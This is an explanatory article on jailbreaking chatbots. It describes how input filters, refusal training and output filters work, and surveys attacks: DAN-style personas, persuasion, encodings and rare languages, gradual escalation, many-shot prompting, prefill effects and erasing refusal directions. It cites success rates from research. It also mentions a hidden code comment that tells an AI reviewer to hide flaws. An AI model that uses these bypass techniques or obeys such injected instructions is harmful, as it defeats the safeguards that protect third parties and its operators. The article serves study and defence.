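# Jailbreaking Chatbots: How Content Filters Are Bypassed, and Why More Capable Systems Open More Illegal Uses

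## How chatbots block requests, and what counts as a jailbreak

A chatbot is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to write, explain, translate and program. The same explanation of how a lock works can help a locksmith or a burglar, so the companies that run chatbots try to keep them from helping with some things. They publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with the product, train the model to decline certain requests, and run separate programs that inspect what users send and what the model sends back.

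A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to do something its makers meant these safeguards to block. The word comes from iPhone owners, who used it for removing the limits Apple had built into the phone. Whether a trick counts as a jailbreak depends on which safeguard it got past and what the chatbot then produced, which is easiest to see by following one request through the whole system.

### One request, from the user to the answer

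Some help a chatbot gives is dual use, meaning it can serve both lawful and unlawful ends. For example, programmers ask chatbots every day to find flaws in code. But some flaws, called vulnerabilities, let intruders into a computer system. The program's owner wants to find these and repair them, while an intruder wants to find them first, and both would make the same request.

Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, into four classes. A request to find flaws can fall into three of them. Ordinary debugging is benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools could also find is low-risk dual use. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss is high-risk dual use, which Anthropic wants to block until it can better limit access to people it trusts. The fourth class, prohibited use, covers requests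 such as writing ransomware. Requests to find flaws are hard to classify because the right class depends on how well hidden the flaws are, and nobody knows that before looking for them.

An input filter checks the user's request first. It is a type of content filter, a program separate from the chatbot's own model that inspects text or images and blocks what it flags as forbidden. Most content filters are classifiers, models trained to sort content into classes such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI (2025) described classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers. Requests that aren't flagged go through. The company can block a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model, which still answers the user but is less capable of helping with dangerous tasks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified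 the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

A request that gets past the input filter reaches the model, which may still decline it. Safety training is the part of a model's training that teaches it which requests to decline, and a refusal is the model's reply declining a request. The model writes a refusal the same way it writes any other reply, after taking in the whole request. A request that the input filter blocks never reaches the model, though the user may not be able to tell a block from a refusal.

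The model can also help partially. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a form of safety training that judges whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intent is good or bad. A dual-use question can then get a general answer that omits the dangerous detail. In the running example, the model might point out that the code handles passwords carelessly and show how to fix it, without writing a program that exploits the mistake. How much the model helps can also depend on the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers high-risk, and for those accounts the model declines most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally give.

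The output filter comes last and checks the model's answer. Unlike the input filter, it can examine the flaws the model has already found, so it can catch a working attack even if the question looked innocent. In GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained for the purpose identifies the kind of risk the answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is serious. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track patterns inside the model while it is writing. When those patterns suggest that something harmful is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks it.

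Companies also look beyond single exchanges. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly run into its limits and can monitor them more closely, restrict their access, or ban them. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. These measures won't necessarily stop the answer about the code, but they may affect whether the same user gets another.

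Chatbot products differ in which requests they block. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks it from scanning compiled programs or writing exploits. On Fable 5, Anthropic blocked a large share of even the low-risk requests. Clever wording that gets a chatbot to examine source code might therefore bypass a safeguard in one product and be unnecessary in another.

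### Two kinds of mistake

A filter can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, and some do so deliberately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and at first blocked nearly all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, a rough indication of how many harmless requests the old classifier had been catching.

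Refusals go wrong in the same two ways, because a model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless requests, up from 1.1%. That is a good trade if the severe requests are as bad as OpenAI thinks, though it means turning away more people with legitimate questions, such as biology students.

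### The pipeline in symbols

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, put the whole path into one expression:

`Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))`

The formula reads from the inside out. P is the prompt, the text the user sends. The inner Filter is the input filter, which returns P unchanged if it classifies P as safe and otherwise returns nothing or a stock reply. LLM is the large language model, which turns the text it receives into an answer. The outer Filter is the output filter, which checks the answer in the same way. A refusal has no symbol of its own because it is one of the answers LLM can produce.

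To say when an attack has worked, Xin and colleagues need two more pieces. `Filter_bin` is the filter's bare verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Judge is a test, usually another model, that compares the final answer with a harmful goal G and returns 1 if the answer serves that goal. A jailbreak succeeds only if all three of these hold:

`Filter_bin(P) = 0`

`Filter_bin(LLM(P)) = 0`

`Judge(G, Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))) = 1`

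A successful jailbreak requires three failures in one exchange: the input filter fails to flag the harmful request, the model doesn't refuse it, and the output filter fails to flag the harmful response before it reaches the user.

The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a transformation in which the attacker turns a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The judge must compare the model's answer with the original request and ignore the disguised prompt, because that prompt may look nothing like what the attacker wants.

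The three conditions are stricter than those many researchers have used. Xin and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations tested the model alone, without the filters. An attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests for which a technique obtains a harmful answer. A rate measured on `LLM(P)` reflects how well safety training holds up by itself, and it can be far higher than the rate a user would get with the finished product. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra's refusals also measure the model alone, and the company notes that they cover only one layer of protection.

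This simplified notation omits a weaker model that takes over flagged requests. Because it treats each exchange separately, it also omits account monitoring and any plan that a user spreads over several conversations.

### What is not a jailbreak

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Suppose the code in the example came from a stranger, who left a comment in it telling any AI reviewer to report that the program has no flaws. If the chatbot obeys, the stranger has manipulated it at the user's expense, and its reply contains nothing forbidden. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no sure way of telling them apart.

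Willison (2024), a programmer who helped to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt that an application's developer wrote, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. But Pillar Security, a security company, has noted that two widely used catalogues of attacks on AI systems, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI calls prompt injection "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" when the instructions are hidden in outside material. The direct kind is close to jailbreaking, and an attacker can also hide a jailbreak inside an indirect one. The distinction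 is still useful because the defences differ, since a company defends against jailbreaks to protect other people from its user, but the user is the one it protects from hidden instructions.

People can also get forbidden answers by changing the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's filters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading systems, says that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. The developer cannot restore them, because the copy is on someone else's machine. In the notation, a jailbreak changes only P, whereas this method changes LLM and removes both Filters. Someone who wants a forbidden answer may not care about the difference, but it matters for judging filters, because an answer from a model running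 without filters is not evidence that a filter failed.

Chatbots sometimes answer a forbidden request that is asked plainly. AISI found that coverage can be patchy even within one category of misuse, with some malicious requests getting a direct answer and no jailbreak needed. This is a failure for the company under any definition, but the two formal definitions differ on whether it counts as a jailbreak. Under the conditions of Xin and colleagues, any prompt will do, so a plain question that gets a harmful answer counts as a success. *SoK* starts from a request that the model would normally refuse, so the same exchange does not qualify. The *SoK* definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "jailbreak", which implies getting past a restriction.

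### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer asks for help with a bug in her own login page, and the input filter flags the request by mistake. She rewords it without the word "attack" and gets her answer. She has got past a safeguard, but the answer harms nobody, so the Judge returns 0 and, under the three conditions, this is not a jailbreak.

Anthropic instead calls a bypass "minor" when the user gets into the safety margin, or sometimes a little way into ambiguous territory, but does not reach the behaviour the company most wants to prevent. When *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reported that users had bypassed the model's restrictions almost at once, Anthropic's view was that every jailbreak reported so far was minor.

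Both uses of the term have merit. An engineer who maintains the filter wants to know about the developer's rewording, because the same trick might get a worse request through. The stricter test is better for measuring how much harm jailbreaks do, because counting the developer would inflate the total with people who only wanted help they should have received. Under that test, her case is a false positive that she got around.

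In the opposite case, a user gets forbidden text but finds it useless. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on why the text is useless. If the model stops refusing but produces vague or garbled text that does not do what the user asked, a careful Judge returns 0 and the attempt has failed. If the text is exactly what the user asked for but any search engine would have supplied it, the safeguards have failed and the jailbreak is real, though of little use to the user. The first step in Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks is to assess how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the scoring stops and the finding counts as "Informational".

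Confident, detailed answers that are wrong are harder to score. A judging model may well rate them as harmful, because they look complete and it can't test them in a laboratory. AISI cautions about its own results that a model's compliance with a request does not show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it. An attack success rate therefore counts answers that look harmful to the judge, including some that would not work.

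### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. For example, some wording might get the chatbot to look for one type of flaw in one type of program, but stop working as soon as the user asks for anything more. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI adds the condition that the attacker does not have to redesign it for each new request.

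AISI calls an attack "universal" if it works across a range of malicious requests on a given model. Anthropic uses the word for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. An attack can meet either definition without working on another company's chatbot or carrying over from cybersecurity to biology.

Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious harm seldom comes from a single answer. OpenAI reasons that an attacker seeking a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with one problem after another, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of defence. A universal jailbreak saves the attacker most of the work of finding a new narrow jailbreak at each step, where every failed attempt is another chance to be detected by account monitoring.

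## How users talk a chatbot out of refusing

A model generates refusals the same way it generates any other reply, so users can make a refusal less likely by changing what the conversation contains. People have invented characters for the model to play, claimed credentials they lacked, written in code and pasted in long runs of examples, mostly without knowing how the model works internally.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced such tricks to two weaknesses in safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still sort jailbreaks by these two causes.

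### The two causes

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that could give out the secret recipe for its ginger biscuits, but the bakery has trained it to refuse.

Competing objectives arise because a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, and safety training then teaches it to refuse some of those instructions. A customer who asks outright for the recipe gets a refusal. If she asks for a short story in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the biscuits, the objectives conflict. A convincing story would include the amounts of flour and ginger, and the rest of the model's training discourages it from refusing to write it. The model may write the story and reveal the recipe.

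Mismatched generalisation means that the model has abilities its safety training never covered. Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to keep a recipe secret, using only English examples of requests to refuse. The model also learned to read Welsh from its general training text. A customer who asks in Welsh may get the recipe, because the model can understand the question but was never trained to refuse one like it.

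The remedies differ too. The bakery can settle the conflict over the story by training the model to put secrecy first, but the model will then refuse some customers who only want a story about a bakery. It can close the Welsh gap by adding Welsh examples, but then it has to do the same for every other language and format the model can read. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would solve neither problem. The conflict comes from what the training rewards, whatever the model's size, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

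Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building jailbreaks from it. They tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards). Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. When told not to use the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 answered 25%. When the instructions instead invited an apology, it answered none, which suggests that their content mattered, not just the extra text. Combinations of simple tricks reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

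This is good evidence that the two causes help predict which jailbreaks will work. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data or the models' internal activity. *Jailbroken* presents the causes as hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them that way.

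### Personas and fiction

In the best-known early jailbreak, users told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who had no rules. Personas exploit competing objectives, because a chatbot is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot told to stay in character as DAN is pushed to comply, because a character with no rules would not refuse.

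Training against personas worked quickly where a company tried it. In Wei and colleagues' test, one popular persona prompt got harmful answers to 75% of requests from GPT-4 and to none from Claude v1.3, which Anthropic appears to have trained to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack in the test failed on Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless control request that used the same role-play, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of trick. Anthropic had blocked role-play attacks without removing the conflict those attacks exploit.

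Persona prompts spread because users shared them online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, which included Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 clusters, which they called "jailbreak communities", although the members are prompts, not people. More than 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. The 11 larger ones included DAN and its close variants, a group that set up a fictional world, and a group that claimed the conversation was an exception to the usual rules.

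The people who shared jailbreak prompts were mostly amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. A core of 28 accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Some Discord users asked others not to repost a prompt in public, to avoid detection.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited, and ran each combination five times on each of six models. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average attack success rate was 69%, and the best prompt came close to 100%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for over 240 days.

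These rates overstate the danger, because the forbidden topics included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying as well as malware and physical harm. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of about 71% of the prompts fell below 10%. The most effective prompt still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of its words brought that back up to 86%. The update therefore seems to have been better at blocking familiar wordings than the methods behind them.

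Two studies from 2025 looked again at prompts shared by ordinary users. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, rewrote each in 71 ways and tested the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts clearly succeeded. The models blocked 53%, and nearly all the rest drew partial or ambiguous answers. Role-play was still among the more successful approaches, at 3.5%. The drop from Shen and colleagues' 69% is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate because many of the 71 rewritings may have spoiled prompts that worked before, and the totals in *PrompTrend* do not quite add up. The study's differences between individual models deserve little weight.

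*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) drew on 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat in vocabulary, structure or readability. This fits Shen and colleagues' picture of jailbreakers as amateurs. But Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful whenever software rated both the user's words and the chatbot's as toxic. That rough measure would include an exchange of crude jokes and miss a polite, successful request for a poison.

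### Persuasion and claimed authority

A user can also argue for a request instead of presenting it as fiction. The customer might tell the bakery's chatbot that she is the new head baker, or that her grandmother is ill and longs for the biscuits. This again exploits competing objectives, because a good reason for a request makes helping look more appropriate. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) adds that models learn to give way to experts, flattery and urgency because people do so in the conversations used to train them.

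In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) systematically tested whether persuasion could get chatbots to answer harmful requests. They listed 40 persuasion techniques, ranging from logical appeals to threats, from research in psychology, marketing and related fields, and trained a model to rewrite plain harmful requests using these techniques. With up to ten tries per request, the rewritten versions succeeded more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. An answer counted as a success only if another model gave it the top score for harmfulness.

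Later training has reduced this weakness without removing it. Emotional manipulation was the most effective of the rewritings that Gasmi and colleagues tried in 2025, but it worked only 4.9% of the time. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) got much higher rates with requests that the model was less firmly trained to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini complied with 33% of these objectionable requests without persuasion and 72% with it. One would expect persuasion to have the most effect on requests like these, which the model sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses.

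The same group then ran a stricter version on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion again raised compliance (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, 2026). All three are the smaller, cheaper models of their generation, so the companies' strongest models may resist persuasion better.

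It is hard to train a model to resist persuasion because users' claims are sometimes true. Head bakers do forget recipes, and a user who claims to be a nurse when asking about overdoses may well be one. The model cannot check these claims, so training it to ignore them also makes it less useful to people who make them honestly.

### Encodings and rare languages

Disguising a request exploits mismatched generalisation, as asking the question in Welsh does. The classic case is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, used to send files by email. Large models learned to read Base64 from the text they trained on, but in 2023 their safety training probably contained few or no requests written in it.

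Wei and colleagues' results with Base64 show that the ability to read encoded text can make a chatbot easier to jailbreak. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 did so for only 3%, because it usually could not understand the text. GPT-4 was likewise safer with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher that it mostly could not read, and 62% of its replies were too confused to classify.

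Translating requests into a rarely used language worked the same way. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages got a harmful answer to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English.

Encodings have since become much less effective. In the 2025 tests by Gasmi and colleagues, Base64 worked 2.7% of the time and ROT13 1.2%, less often than emotional manipulation or role-play, although the models could read both encodings far better than GPT-4 could in 2023. An encoding follows a fixed rule, so a developer can convert thousands of training examples automatically. Rare languages take more work because someone has to check the translations. But the same mismatch returns whenever a model gains an ability that its safety training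 doesn't yet cover.

### Gradual escalation and long contexts

The customer could also begin by asking the bakery's chatbot about the history of ginger biscuits, then ask what makes them crisp, and reach the recipe after several more questions, each a small step from the last. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described this kind of escalation, which they called Crescendo, and showed that it worked on leading chatbots of the time. It works partly because, by the later questions, the conversation is full of the model's own helpful answers, and its general training favours continuing in the same way. It also works because safety training that consists mainly of single questions prepares a model poorly for a request that becomes forbidden only gradually.

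Salespeople use a version of escalation called the foot in the door, in which someone who has agreed to a small request finds it harder to refuse a larger one. Zeng and colleagues list it as a persuasion technique, and in 2025 the Wharton group reported that commitment, the principle behind it, was among the principles that increased compliance. Escalation differs from decomposition, in which the user splits a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless and may never ask for the forbidden thing itself.

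Long contexts gave users another way to get past refusals. A model's context is all the text it can take into account at once, and models can learn from examples there without further training. A user who shows the model three product descriptions in a certain style can expect the fourth to match. A user can also fill the context with invented exchanges in which a chatbot answers forbidden questions, and the model may then continue the pattern by answering the user's own. An early version with only a few examples worked on 53% of the requests that Wei and colleagues put to GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3.

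In 2024, when some models could accept whole books as input, Anthropic's researchers tried the technique with up to 256 invented exchanges and called it many-shot jailbreaking. Harmful answers became steadily more common as the number of examples grew. Training the model to refuse such requests raised the number of examples an attacker needed, but a long enough list still worked. The weakness came directly from two improvements users wanted, longer contexts and better learning from examples.

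Newer attacks in both families target models that reason at length. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 published jailbreak attacks and describe one that uses long stretches of harmless reasoning to make a model less likely to refuse. They caution that researchers have tested many of these attacks only on particular models and seldom against defences.

### Why the first words matter so much

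The techniques look very different, but many only have to get the model to start its answer without a refusal. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If the bakery's chatbot has already written that the dough needs two spoons of ginger, the most natural continuation is the next ingredient.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed how much depends on the start of a chatbot's reply. They studied two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, each with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama 2 began its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time.

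Researchers also gave the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, the first words of a refusal and had it continue. This cut the share of requests that got harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Such a model could therefore look fairly safe if its answers were made to begin with a refusal.

To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model as they continued the same harmful answer. At each position *k* they measured

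`D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )`

Here *x* is the request and *y_<k* is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The two π terms are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the original assign to every possible next token. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the rate at which the safety-trained models completed it rose from near zero to over 50%.

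Ordinary training easily produces this pattern. People who write example answers for a model don't start explaining something dangerous and then refuse partway through. When the model practises on its own answers, it soon learns to refuse immediately, so it rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to learn to stop there.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues deliberately added such examples, with answers that begin badly and then turn into a refusal, which made the models harder to jailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the idea further with a staged form of training. Between the 20th and the 100th token, this training suppressed the tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. The models were also more resistant when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer.

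Some models that people can download still have this weakness. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that two small open-weight models refuse less when they have to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. This format leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal.

### A switch inside the model

A second line of research looked for refusal in the model's internal activity. As a model reads a request, it represents the text at each stage of processing as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these lists for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

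`r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)`

The result, r, is a direction in that space. The researchers computed it at many points in the model and kept the version that controlled refusal best. In all 13 open-weight models they studied, erasing this direction from the model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

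People who use a chatbot through a company's website can't change its internals this way, but what they type might weaken the same refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues saw this happen as the model processed requests containing one kind of jailbreak, strings of apparent nonsense found by a computer search. They did not show that personas or persuasion have the same effect.

Later work found several refusal directions rather than one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of requests, including crime, hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests for things the model cannot do. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 had nearly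 the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

A model can also detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's internal activity. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar signal partway through an answer. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn, the model's activity at that marker clearly distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker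 at the ordinary words of the answer.

Safety training therefore creates only a shallow link between recognising harm and acting on it. This is encouraging for defenders, because a separate program can detect that the model has recognised harm even when the model fails to act on it. OpenAI's classifiers that track patterns inside the model while it writes depend on a similar signal.

### What still works in 2026

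Companies have trained their chatbots to refuse many well-known jailbreak phrases. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. In their pilot runs, it often refused prompts that used these phrases, such as announcements of a special mode or orders to ignore its instructions.

ChatGPT was much less firm about refusing to help with surveillance, the subject Hussain and Vincent were studying. They sent 55 prompts that used jailbreak techniques from earlier research and 55 that simply stated the task. ChatGPT gave substantial help with 40 of the first group and 33 of the second, so often no trick was necessary. The two groups asked for different things, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the techniques added. The results aren't a general failure rate either, because Hussain and Vincent developed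 the prompts by trying them on ChatGPT, and some described tasks with lawful uses, such as facial recognition across several cameras.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6 Astra gave almost no unsafe responses to the most severe requests. These results seem to conflict with the surveillance results, but both can be true because companies concentrate safety training on the subjects they fear most, and a model can refuse reliably on those subjects but not on others. The model's safety training may not have carried over to surveillance, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation, or OpenAI may have decided to allow more surveillance requests. The model's answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

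Mia and colleagues likewise conclude that current models resist plain harmful requests much better than earlier ones but that this does not make them robust to jailbreaks. Their own experiments used only two small open-weight models, so the conclusion rests mostly on the literature they reviewed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed when combined, as combinations did in 2023.

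Hussain and Vincent read every ChatGPT answer themselves and found that some contained a refusal followed by detailed instructions or working code. An automatic count of stock refusal phrases would have recorded those answers as safe.

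## What input and output filters catch, and what they block by mistake

When a chatbot refuses a request and then supplies working code anyway, its safety training has failed. An output filter can still block the answer because it checks the whole text, including what follows the refusal. The company has to decide how suspicious a text must look before the filter blocks it, and nearly everyone affected by that decision is a harmless user.

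### From written rules to a threshold

A classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic makes most of its examples artificially. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard and blocking recipes for mustard gas.

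A model trained only to be helpful then writes many requests and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a forbidden subject even when it is disguised. Anthropic also adds harmless questions from contractors, to keep the classifier from flagging too many harmless requests.

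The trained classifier gives each text a score, which can serve as an estimated probability that the text is harmful. The company picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose the bakery from the previous section puts a filter in front of its chatbot. A question about oven temperature might score 0.3, and a request for every ingredient by weight 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 blocks only the ingredient request, while a threshold of 0.2 also blocks the harmless question about the oven. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, any threshold will block some harmless requests or let some harmful ones through.

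Sharma and colleagues tested many combinations of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the filters to block at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

Filtering output is also harder because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. So Anthropic's classifier produces a new score after every token, each predicting something about the complete answer. If any score passes the threshold, the text stops there, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

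### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests stops 99 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it also stops about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

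`(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.019`

or about one in 51. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, the base rate being how common the harmful requests were to begin with. The same filter would be right 99.5% of the time if half of all requests were harmful.

Suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. It now stops 90 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. That is nine more harmful requests let through and 4,500 fewer harmless ones blocked. This trade-off is easy to accept when the harmful requests are for insults or bad legal advice, but it may not be when they are for help with a biological weapon.

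The arithmetic is also why a company shouldn't ban someone over a single flag. Repeated flags on the same account are better evidence of misuse, though a toxicologist could trigger many of them through legitimate work.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and general models

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The bakery could block every message that contains "ginger". This takes almost no computing power, but it blocks a customer who asks about ginger because of an allergy, and it misses one who asks for "the spice in your biscuits".

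Trained classifiers take more of the context into account. To test how well they do this, Xin and colleagues collected 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They first ran six filters on these prompts without any jailbreaks. One was o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, which they used as a judge.

| Filter | Type | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Delay per exchange |
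|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Trained classifier | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Trained classifier | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | Trained to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | Trained to detect prompt injection | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | Test of a model's internal calculations | 97% | 12% | 41 s |
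| o3 | General model used as a judge | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |

PromptGuard caught every harmful prompt only because it flagged everything. Other filters blocked harmless prompts, including a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed in recent decades and a request for a poem about the Holocaust. Xin and colleagues conclude that these filters, though far more sophisticated than word lists, still react to word patterns that resemble harmful content.

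The harmless prompts in this test were deliberately close to the harmful ones, so error rates on everyday requests should be much lower. But half the prompts were harmful, which inflates the filters' precision, the share of their flags that are correct. Llama Guard's precision was 94% in this test. At the same error rates, it would stop 96 harmful requests and about 60,000 harmless ones among the million requests above, for a precision below 0.2%.

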